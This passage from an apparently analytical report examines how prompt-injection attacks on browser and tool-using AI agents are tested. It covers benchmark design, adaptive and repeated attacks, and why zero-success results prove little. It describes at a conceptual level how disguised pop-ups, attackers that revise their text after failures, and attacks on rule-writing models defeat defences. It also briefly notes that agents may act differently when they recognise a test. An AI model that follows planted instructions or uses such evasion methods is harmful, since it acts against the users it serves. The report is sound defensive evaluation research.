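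Auto mode cut the number of broken scenarios from 81 to one for Opus 4.8, which is much easier to fool than Opus 5. Opus 5's true rate against attacks like these is therefore probably well below 2.3%, though how far below is a matter of judgement.

### What zero can show in a comparison

A test too small to establish a very low attack success rate can still give strong evidence that a defence works. On the same 129 scenarios, attacks against Opus 5 succeeded in 11 without auto mode and in none with it. The other 118 scenarios had the same result both times, so they don't help show which setup is safer.

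If auto mode made no difference, each of the 11 scenarios that changed would have been equally likely to break in either run. The chance that all 11 would break only in the run without auto mode is the same as the chance of 11 heads in a row:

0.5¹¹ = 1/2,048 ≈ 0.0005.

The usual version of this calculation, called a sign test, doubles the figure to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction. The resulting *p*-value is about 0.001, so luck is a poor explanation and the safeguards almost certainly helped on these scenarios.

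Clustering weakens this evidence but probably doesn't eliminate it. If the 11 scenarios were equivalent to only six independent ones, the *p*-value would be about 0.03, still below the conventional limit of 0.05. With five, it would be about 0.06, slightly above the limit.

Miller recommends comparing models on the same questions wherever possible, because differences in question difficulty then largely cancel out. Bowyer and colleagues agree that pairing helps, but found that the standard error bars for paired comparisons are unreliable in small tests. The sign test avoids these error bars by calculating the probability directly.

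With auto mode on, attacks broke no scenarios against Opus 5 and one against Opus 4.8. A difference of one scenario could easily be due to chance, and the same sign test gives a *p*-value of 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. The confidence intervals also overlap almost entirely, with upper bounds of 2.3% for Opus 5 and 3.6% for Opus 4.8. If attacks break no scenarios against one model, they must break at least six against the other for the sign test to give a *p*-value below 0.05.

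The scenario counts without safeguards, 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5, also don't establish a difference between the two models. Anthropic doesn't say which scenarios they had in common, but the *p*-value is at least 0.5 whatever the overlap, so Sonnet 5's slight advantage over ten tries could easily be luck.

In Anthropic's computer-use test with thinking off, the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic switched on extra safeguards. The rise came from one additional success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic called it indistinguishable from noise. A fall of one success would be equally weak evidence that the safeguards helped.

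### The assumption underneath

All of these calculations treat a test as a random sample. Miller asks readers to imagine that a test's questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen collection, so that the score estimates the result for the whole collection. For prompt injection, that collection would have to be the attacks that matter to users. Anthropic describes its 129 environments as "curated", so people chose them. That is sensible for a demanding test, but it doesn't produce a random sample.

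The choice of test attacks can make an upper bound too high or too low. Professional testers' attacks are better than most on the live web, so an upper bound of 2.3% may overstate the danger from ordinary malicious pages. But it may understate the danger from kinds of attack the testers left out.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives an example of the second problem. On a selection of existing test cases, no attack succeeded against any version of the agent, including the one with no defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. An upper bound calculated from the first result would have applied only to cases like those selected, no matter how many were tested.

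Statistical corrections can't fully repair a sample that leaves things out. In one of Qiu's tests, the method of choosing programming tasks could not select any from nine of the 12 repositories, and no reweighting of the chosen tasks could make up for the missing ones. If Anthropic tested ten times as many independent scenarios and found no successes, its upper bound would fall to 0.23%, but that bound would still not apply to a kind of attack that the test could not have included.

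## Do the test suites resemble the web that agents meet?

Companies keep most of their test scenarios private, but several research groups publish their test sites, user tasks and attacks, so outsiders can see how a test's design affects its results. Most of the models in these public tests are older than the ones people browse with today, but the same design choices can distort a private test of a new model.

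### How WASP is built

A test needs a user task, an attacker's goal, websites the agent can use safely, a place where an attacker could plausibly write, and a way to judge whether the attack worked. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, combines all five. Its sites are working copies of GitLab and Reddit on a private server, filled with pages from the real sites. The user tasks are easy, such as commenting on a GitLab issue or upvoting a post. The attacker can post issues and comments like any other member of the site, but can't add pop-ups, change the layout or edit what other people wrote.

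WASP has 21 attacker goals, including deleting the user's project, changing the email address on the user's account and posting abuse in the user's name. It combines each goal with two user tasks and two kinds of injection, which gives 84 cases.

Evtimov and colleagues measure an attack's success in two ways. They use a language model to judge, from the agent's reasoning and actions, whether the agent began to follow the injection. They use fixed rules to check the final state of the site, for instance whether the project still exists. They also check whether the agent completed the user's own task.

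### Agents too clumsy to do harm

Agents began to follow the injection in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and setup, but reached the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Four of the setups show how differently the two measures can behave:

| Model | Protection | Began to follow the injection | Reached the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction hierarchy | 45 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 30% |
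| GPT-4o | Warning in the system prompt | 14 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None added | 45 of 84 | 3 of 84 | 61% |
| o1 | Instruction hierarchy | 72 of 84 | 14 of 84 | 70% |

No attack succeeded against GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and the upper bound on the success rate is 3.5% for both. GPT-4o got this result partly because it ignored most of the injections. GPT-4o-mini began to follow more than half of them but failed to finish, which is unsurprising given that it completed only 30% of the user's easy tasks. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". In one GPT-4o run, the agent opened the user's account settings as the attacker wanted, then lost track of the injection and went looking for the user's original issue, which it never found.

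In a test like this, the attack success rate is the product of three shares:

share of attacks the agent sees × share of those it follows × share of those it finishes.

WASP sends the agent straight to the hostile page, so the first share should be close to 100%. o1 followed 86% of the attacks and finished 19% of those it followed, which gives an overall success rate of 17%. A better agent that finished 90% of the attacks it followed would have to follow fewer than 19% of attacks just to match o1's result. A more capable agent is therefore more dangerous under attack, unless training or safeguards also make hijacking rarer.

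The agents in WASP were weak even at ordinary GitLab and Reddit tasks from WebArena, where o1 completed 21% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 2%. Unprotected agents completed 58% to 91% of the tasks in the 2026 MicroNet test, so an attack is now much less likely to fail just because the agent can't carry it out.

In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced StakeBench, which tests agents in an imitation online shop. They tested two agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are also older models. Of the 3,168 runs, 1,872 used indirect injection, and the injections succeeded in 41.67% to 68.59% of those, depending on the agent and model.

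For attacks that push the agent into an unwanted purchase, the researchers varied where Browser Use started. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent began at the shop's homepage and in 97.2% when it began at the injection. Judging from the records of the runs, the difference seems to have come from agents that failed before they reached the hostile text, so a more reliable agent would have reached it more often.

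### What the attacker asks for

An agent is more likely to follow an injection that resembles its current task. StakeBench's purchase attacks succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs when the attacker's product was in the category the user wanted, and in 28% to 31% when it was in another category. Attacks with goals other than a purchase succeeded in 6% of runs for one agent and 28% for the other.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found an even larger effect with email. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, and in 16.67% when the user asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more resembles the user's task.

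VPI-Bench has 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacks appear visibly on the screen, so they also reach agents that work only from screenshots. In the open-source Browser Use software, GPT-5 completed the attacker's task in 84% to 97% of cases on the shopping, travel and news sites, 77% on Messenger and 50% on the email service. In the same software, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 completed it in 74% to 100% of cases on the first three sites. GPT-4o's rates were similar on the shopping and travel sites but much lower on the news site.

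Results varied much more for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ran in Anthropic's own computer-use software. It completed none of the attacks on the news site but 51% of those on Messenger. Testing on the news site alone would have shown zero successful attacks for an agent that was hijacked in about half the Messenger tests. The news task was to summarise the day's stories, which requires no private data, and a pop-up giving orders looks out of place there. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised about two thirds of the attacks on that site, but fewer than 16% of those sent by email.

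A suite of drastic demands unrelated to the user's task will therefore tend to give low attack success rates, even for an agent that would fall for a more ordinary request. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested this with pop-ups that look like routine website notices and don't reveal where their buttons lead. Several defences had cut the success rate of VPI-Bench's explicit pop-ups to nearly zero. The disguised pop-ups succeeded against an undefended browser agent in 89.3% of runs. WARD, the filter that caught 99.7% of attacks in its developers' test, reduced this only to 87.0%.

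The agent ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that is probably easier to fool than the models in commercial browsers. But that doesn't explain why WARD missed the pages, because it was supposed to catch them regardless of which model the agent used.

The researchers then trained WARD on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0%, which alone would have made the problem look solved, but the retrained filter also flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups of the same design. It had apparently learned what the test's pop-ups looked like.

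### What the agent sees, and what the judge counts

An attack can also fail because part of it never reaches the model. In half of WASP's cases, the attacker's goal was written where an agent working from screenshots might not see all of it. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which worked from screenshots, began to follow 81% of these injections but never achieved the attacker's goal. When the goal was in ordinary visible text, the model began to follow only 26% of injections but achieved the goal in 7% of cases. Evtimov and colleagues think the hidden text explains the difference. Anthropic avoided this problem in its July 2026 browser test by choosing scenarios in which the agent would always see the attack.

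Attack success rates also depend on how a test suite defines success. On VPI-Bench's news site, GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 94.7% of cases and completed it in 49.1%. Some of the incomplete attempts still did damage. If the attacker wants a file uploaded and then deleted, an agent that only uploads it has failed the task, but the attacker has the file. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a similar gap in AgentDojo between a strict check, which requires the attacker's action to have the right details, and a looser count that also includes attempts with wrong or missing details.

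Some harm doesn't show up in the user's task. In StakeBench, attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs, while the user's task went noticeably wrong in only about 19%. Other attacks harm a seller, for instance by making the agent post a misleading review. A judge that checks only for harm to the user would miss these attacks.

The judge's mistakes are a particular problem when attack success rates are near zero. StakeBench uses GPT-5 to judge whether an attack succeeded, and GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 90.66% of those decisions. That is accurate enough to tell a 40% success rate from a 70% one, but not 0% from 2%, because the judge's errors could easily outnumber the successful attacks. For rates that low, a test needs fixed rules or server records of what the agent did, and someone should still read a sample of the attacks recorded as failures.

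### When a test is harsher than real use

Some design choices make agents look more vulnerable than they would be in practice. WASP's attacker normally knows exactly what the user has asked for, which a stranger posting on a public forum usually wouldn't. When Evtimov and colleagues took that knowledge away, Claude Sonnet 3.7 began to follow 32% of injections, down from 50%, and reached the attacker's goal in none, down from 3.6%. An attacker who emails a particular person may be able to guess the task, so WASP's assumption is fair for some attacks.

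Research tests also tend to leave out a finished product's safeguards. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed every attack on VPI-Bench's shopping site when it ran in Browser Use, but it completed 32% in Anthropic's own software. Cao and colleagues attribute some of the gap between the two kinds of agent to Anthropic's protections, though the comparison is rough because the agents ran different sets of cases. MicroNet went further than any of these tests by making the model obey nearly every planted instruction it received.

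The frequency of attacks is also unrealistic. Every WASP case contains an injection, whereas the largest scan of the live web found one on about one page in 100,000. The attack success rate in WASP therefore doesn't measure the chance that an attack succeeds during an ordinary browsing session.

### A year of injections from live pages

The test data closest to the real web comes from the team behind BrowseSafe, Perplexity's filter. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except for an injection in one of them. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a page that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the attacker's text unchanged but rewrote much of the surrounding page to protect privacy.

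They began with about 1.15 million pages flagged by a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three models vote on whether each page contained an attempt to redirect an agent, and only 5.3% passed. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those, at most about 11% of its alarms would have been real. That fits the earlier calculation that false alarms outnumber real ones when attacks are rare.

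This way of collecting pages misses any injection that neither the classifier nor the phrase list noticed, and those are the ones a defender would most like to study. BrowseSafe++ therefore resembles the attacks Perplexity's tools could already find.

It is still much more varied than a suite that researchers write themselves. The pages are in more than 70 languages, and in 24.4% of pairs the injection shares no language with the page around it, usually because someone has put English instructions on a page in another language. English appears in 89% of the injections and 78% of the pages.

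Each page comes in four views: HTML, Markdown (a simplified text format), an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers give to screen readers) and a screenshot. Different agents read different views, so the researchers checked that every injection survived in all four. Models still missed different attacks in different views. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.70% of attacks in its best text view and 87.68% when a detection in any of the three text views counted. A test in one view may therefore not predict how well a product that uses another will do.

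A fixed test suite goes out of date quickly. The researchers labelled each injection by its type, its place on the page and its goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these labels by the end of 2025, and another 133 appeared by 21 September 2026. A suite that covered only the first 481 would have lacked more than a fifth of the combinations known by September 2026. It would not necessarily have missed a fifth of the attacks, because some of the missing combinations may be very rare.

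Most of these injections were weak. The researchers ran them unchanged on 1,024 tasks with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. This supports Google's view that most of the injections it found on the web were crude. When an automated attacker revised the same injections after each failure, it succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41% of the tasks. A highly realistic test can therefore give a result close to zero and still be a poor guide to how an agent would fare against a competent attacker.

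### Why a low score on AgentDojo proves little now

A test is saturated when so many systems do well on it that it no longer separates good ones from mediocre ones. AgentDojo, the test behind many of the results for CaMeL and FIDES, is nearly saturated when researchers use its ready-made attacks.

AgentDojo pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. The current version has 949 pairs, which *SecOPD* (2026) breaks down into 560 in office work, 144 in banking, 140 in travel and 105 in Slack. An attack that worked on every banking pair and nowhere else would have an overall success rate of only 15%. The agent works through tools such as "send email" and doesn't browse web pages, so AgentDojo leaves out most of what makes a browser hard to defend. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's judge checks the final state of the environment and the agent's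 tool calls, which makes the scoring less subjective than relying on a model's opinion.

In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, which left little room for a defence to show an improvement. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the rate to 0.0%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks then succeeded 8.2% of the time against the same filtered agent, so the test environment could still expose a weakness that the standard attack missed.

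Developers can train on public attacks, but some of these attacks may also simply be too obvious. In tests by Cao and colleagues, all six commercial models used as detectors caught every WASP injection. So did Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that came out shortly before WASP and so could hardly have learned the attacks from it. Resistance to WASP's original attacks is therefore very weak evidence of an agent's security today.

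Some developers have changed the attacker in a test suite without changing the environment. The report on *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) uses a version of AgentDojo in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrites each attack until it succeeds or six tries have failed. Scores from this version can't be compared with scores from the original, even though both are called AgentDojo scores.

Attack success also depends on how precisely the user states the task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded in 66.7% of banking cases when the user left the agent the most freedom, and in 13.9% when the user specified everything. People use browser agents largely to avoid specifying everything, so a suite of precise requests will make an agent look safer than it is.

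An agent can also score zero by asking questions. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with AgentDojo's default instructions. The records showed that the agent had often put off payments because the request lacked details, so the researchers switched to instructions that told it to act without asking for clarification. Asking first protects users if the product does it too, but the original zero doesn't show that the model would have resisted an attack in a task it was willing to carry out.

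### Whether agents recognise a test

An agent might behave differently if it works out that a page belongs to a test, which it could infer from a copy of a famous site at an odd address or private data that looks invented. It might then be more careful than usual, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. It might also decide that nothing real is at stake and go along with the attack, which would make the rate too high. WASP, VPI-Bench, StakeBench and BrowseSafe++ measure whether attacks succeed and were not designed to isolate this effect, so its size and direction are unknown for prompt injection.

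There is better evidence on whether a model that can recognise an attack will resist it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the BrowseSafe++ pages twice, once with a request to detect injections and once with an ordinary user task. In 11,035 cases, a model followed an injection during the task. In 74% of those cases, the same model had flagged the same page as an attack when asked to check. The test counted even partial moves towards the attacker's instruction and told the agents not to pause for confirmation, so there were probably more cases than there would be in a real product. Even so, a model's ability to spot an attack when asked is a poor guide to whether it will resist one during an ordinary task.

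## What happens when the attacker adapts and tries many times?

The injections that Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected from live pages rarely worked until an automated attacker could revise them after each failure. Adaptive attackers have also got past defences that stopped nearly every attack in static tests. How much this should worry users depends on what advantages the researchers gave the attackers, since some had hundreds of tries, knew the user's task or could read the model's reasoning.

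### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025) retested 12 published defences. Two of them target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others target prompt injection. Most of the 12 originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

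AgentDojo's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks on StruQ always succeeded, although they only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters in the study, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

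Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take, so they set no tight limit on attackers' computing power. Some attackers could inspect the defended model's internals, some saw the scores it gave to possible outputs, and some saw only its final output. Attackers facing a filter saw its classification and confidence score. The 90% figure therefore doesn't measure the risk to an ordinary user.

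The MELON defense runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Attackers who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time, and those who didn't still succeeded 76% of the time.

People did even better than the automated attackers. More than 500 joined an online contest and together broke every scenario, although the static attack had broken none. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on a subset, where an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The 100% is a combined result, and a user is unlikely to face 500 attackers at once.

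Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can't prove a defence robust, only show that strong attempts to break it failed. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and Anthropic now cites the paper in its system cards when it warns about static tests.

A later comparison found a smaller gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on two small open models and recorded the most successful attack on each. Adaptive attacks had a success rate an average of 15.8 percentage points higher than static ones. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases, since the static attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers picked as vulnerable.

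He and colleagues also trained a defence, RETA, which has the model reason about whether each action follows from the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against one model and 3.75% against the other, and no attack reached 10%. If each attack ran on 40 cases, those averages correspond to seven and nine successes in 240 runs. That is much better than the older defences. But He and colleagues also chose the attacks used to test RETA, and the 12 earlier defences had also done well in their creators' own tests.

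### One model, four attackers

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November, provides the clearest evidence that a result of zero successful attacks depends on the attacker. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an agent uses tools for a task such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker could add text to the last tool result. An attack succeeded if the agent's next step was a specific unrelated action, such as logging a set of blood pressure readings, with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted.

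Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker random, mostly harmless goals because they wanted to measure only a model's general tendency to follow a stranger's instructions. A model with that tendency may still refuse to steal data because it recognises theft. The attack success rates they report may therefore be higher than they would be for obviously harmful goals. They argue that the tendency still matters because an attacker could build a harmful sequence out of steps that look harmless.

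In each test, 16 AI agents running on the same model worked together as the attacker. Each agent had up to 20 tries, so a scenario allowed up to 320. The researchers switched off the safeguards that Google normally puts around Gemini, and hid the defending model's reasoning from the attacker. They counted how many of the 100 scenarios the attacker broke:

| Defending model | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
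|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the three Flash models. When another copy of itself attacked, it held out for 150 tries in 87 of the 100 scenarios, and for the full budget in only 66. If Google DeepMind had only had the Flash models to attack with, it could have reported zero successes in 100 scenarios, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on the success rate. The stronger attacker succeeded in 34% of scenarios, more than ten times that bound. The bound would have been calculated correctly, but it would have applied only to attackers like those in the test.

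Smaller changes could also let some attacks succeed. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read the defending model's reasoning, it succeeded in eight scenarios instead of none. In a further analysis with the reasoning hidden, the success rate for the same pair of models was about 1%, and Kurakin and colleagues don't explain why it was no longer zero. Two open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, succeeded in about 3% of scenarios.

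The attacker also did better when it could build on its past successes. Gemini 4 Argon broke 65 scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash when it started with no record of past successes and kept none, and 95 when it could keep such a record and use it. A real attacker would be free to learn in this way, but a test that resets the attacker for each scenario will miss this.

Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models that are better at attacking software are also better at prompt injection. Of the five attacking models they compared, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, with 87.4%. The next best scored 54.4%. Five models are too few to establish much of a pattern. But if a newer model is a better attacker, a report of zero successful attacks can become outdated even though the product hasn't changed.

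The table covers models without safeguards, so it doesn't show the attack success rate for any Google product. The team ran one small test with Google's external defences switched on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in six, with up to 25 tries at each. An existing public attack tool succeeded in two. GLM-5.3's success rate was far below the table's rates for the same Gemini model, but the attacker also had fewer tries and different goals, so it's unclear how much the safeguards contributed.

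None of the scenarios involved a browser, and the study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Two hundred attempts against Claude

Anthropic has tested its models for coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that can make 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives results with extended thinking and without safeguards. The per-attempt rates for February 2026 and July are only roughly comparable, because the February rate is the success rate of an attacker with a single try, while the July rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded.

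| Test and model | Coding, attempts | Coding, scenarios broken | Computer use, attempts | Computer use, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| July 2026, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 57.5% | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| July 2026, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 20.0% | 0.82% | 28.6% |
| July 2026, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 17.5% | 2.25% | 28.6% |
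| July 2026, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 0.54% | 7.1% |

Attackers succeeded far more often when they could try many times. When Opus 4.6 was operating a computer, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but with 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. In the July coding test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, although only about 45 of 8,000 attempts worked. The per-attempt rate alone would make the model look almost immune.

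As in CAISI's test with 25 attempts, though, the success rate rises more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

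Before the February computer-use test, no attack by the previous version of Shade had succeeded against Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic decided that this attacker no longer gave it useful information and asked Gray Swan for a stronger one. The new attacker succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios against each model.

Extended thinking had seemed to stop the old attacker completely. Without it, that attacker broke 28.6% of scenarios for Opus 4.5 and 7.14% for Opus 4.6. Extended thinking made little difference against the new attacker, which broke 85.7% of scenarios for each model when it was off. A company that stopped testing after seeing zero successful attacks would have been wrong about how secure the model was and how much extended thinking protected it.

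Coding results, by contrast, seem to have gotten worse. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in February, with or without safeguards, but in July attacks succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and 13 of 40 against Opus 5. Either the newer models were worse at resisting injections in code or the attacker was stronger. Anthropic's descriptions of the two coding tests don't mention a stronger attacker.

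A stronger attacker is still the more likely explanation. On computer use, where Anthropic had said it would keep the stronger attacker, the share of scenarios broken fell from 78.6% for Opus 4.6 to 50% for Opus 4.8 and 7.1% for Opus 5. It would be odd for the same series of models to improve so much on computer use and decline so much on coding. Anthropic also says in the July card that the coding attacker had trained on the same scenarios with an earlier set of models. If those included models closely related to Opus 4.8, its attacks would suit Opus 4.8 well. But Anthropic didn't test Opus 4.6 and a later model against the same coding attacker in either card, so a real decline is still possible.

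Anthropic writes that the attacker in its computer use tests trained "directly against the test cases", but doesn't name the models used in that training. If they were older models, the attacker may make Opus 5 look safer than it is, as the replayed browser attacks may.

Safeguards helped some models more than others in the July coding test. Anthropic's probes, which check what the agent reads, cut the number of scenarios broken from 13 to four for Opus 5. For Mythos 5 the number rose from eight to 11, even though slightly fewer attempts succeeded. About 35 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, so the scenario count can change a good deal depending on how those successes happen to be spread across scenarios. With the same probes, Opus 4.8 still had 15 broken coding scenarios and eight broken computer-use scenarios, so the probes did not make up for a model's own weak resistance to attacks. Auto mode,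 which did so well in Anthropic's browser tests, also checks the agent's actions, but these tests didn't include that check.

### The Gray Swan contest

The contest that CAISI described in 2026 used human attackers, and its organisers have published fuller results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

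In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The rates therefore exclude harmful actions that the agent mentioned in its reply.

Contestants could see how a model responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted about 68,000 of their attempts. Overall, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. The 3.2% rate is a better estimate of how often an attempt works, but it counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure.

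The number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Contestants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked, even on the most resistant models. If they had spread their attempts evenly over the 13 models, Opus 4.5 would have faced about 21,000 attempts, and the 0.5% success rate against it would mean about 100 successful attacks.

Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, with new scenarios and models, and has used attacks from it to build the IPI benchmark. The version that Anthropic used in July has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, and each attack had worked on several models. The chance of a successful attack on Opus 5 rose from 0.2% with one attempt to 2.0% with 15, and for Opus 4.8 from 0.5% to 5.5%. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

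The benchmark tests repeated attempts but not adaptation. Its attacks come from a fixed list, so the attacker can't use what they learn from the first 14 failures to improve the 15th attempt. Human contestants adapted the attacks while writing them, but they did so against other models.

Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They consider this kind of test nearly exhausted, and ran their own study partly to find out whether such models were really secure. In that study, attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in a third of its scenarios.

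The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer contest, a three-week Gray Swan bounty for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model. Reflection, which makes Beam and is a co-sponsor of the contest, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. The results should be more useful to people choosing a product than another test of bare models.

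### What real attackers lack

Anthropic argues that its coding and computer-use tests favour the attacker because it can train on the exact test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the February card, Anthropic adds that the computer-use scenarios were simplified and that the agent could always find the injection.

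The Gray Swan contest also favored attackers. Contestants saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger, while a stranger planting text on a web page would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues rightly say that their results don't measure how often attacks succeed in real use. They also call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, which is too strong because a better attacker could raise the rates.

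Still, an attacker doesn't need to practise on the victim. Anyone can subscribe to a browser agent and test attacks on their own account, as the researchers who attacked Comet and Atlas did. Failed attempts then have few consequences for the attacker, and the victim faces only the finished attack. If the agent's traffic passes through its maker's servers, the maker might notice the practice, but only if it is looking for it.

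A rehearsed attack also has to work on another user's task and pages. In WASP, injections worked less well when the attacker didn't know the user's task, so the success rate after 200 attempts probably overstates the risk to an ordinary user. The rate after one attempt understates that risk if the attacker has already practised. No test so far has measured how well attacks rehearsed on one account carry over to another.

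The low success rates on attacks from human contests are real progress, but they are weaker evidence of security than they would have been in 2025. People beat the automated attacker in Nasr and colleagues' tests, but by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-Red was far ahead of human contestants. The two comparisons used different targets and rules, so they don't measure a trend precisely. Still, a model that people can hardly ever fool may be fairly easy for another model to fool. For now, that mainly benefits companies with strong models and permission to attack their own products. Criminals can use open models, but those were much less successful at attacking Gemini 4 Argon than Gemini 4 Argon itself was.

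### Defences that held

Most of the defences that failed rely on a model to recognise or resist attacks. The alternative is to enforce rules outside the model. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that researchers have mostly tested this approach with static attacks. They warn that the earlier defences came to look strong through the same kind of testing, and they tried an adaptive attack on Progent, one of the newer systems.

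Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the task needs and how the agent may use them. The check itself is ordinary software, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task. Narisetty and colleagues aimed their attack at that model. They ran three parts of AgentDojo three times and averaged the results:

| Part of AgentDojo | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
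|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

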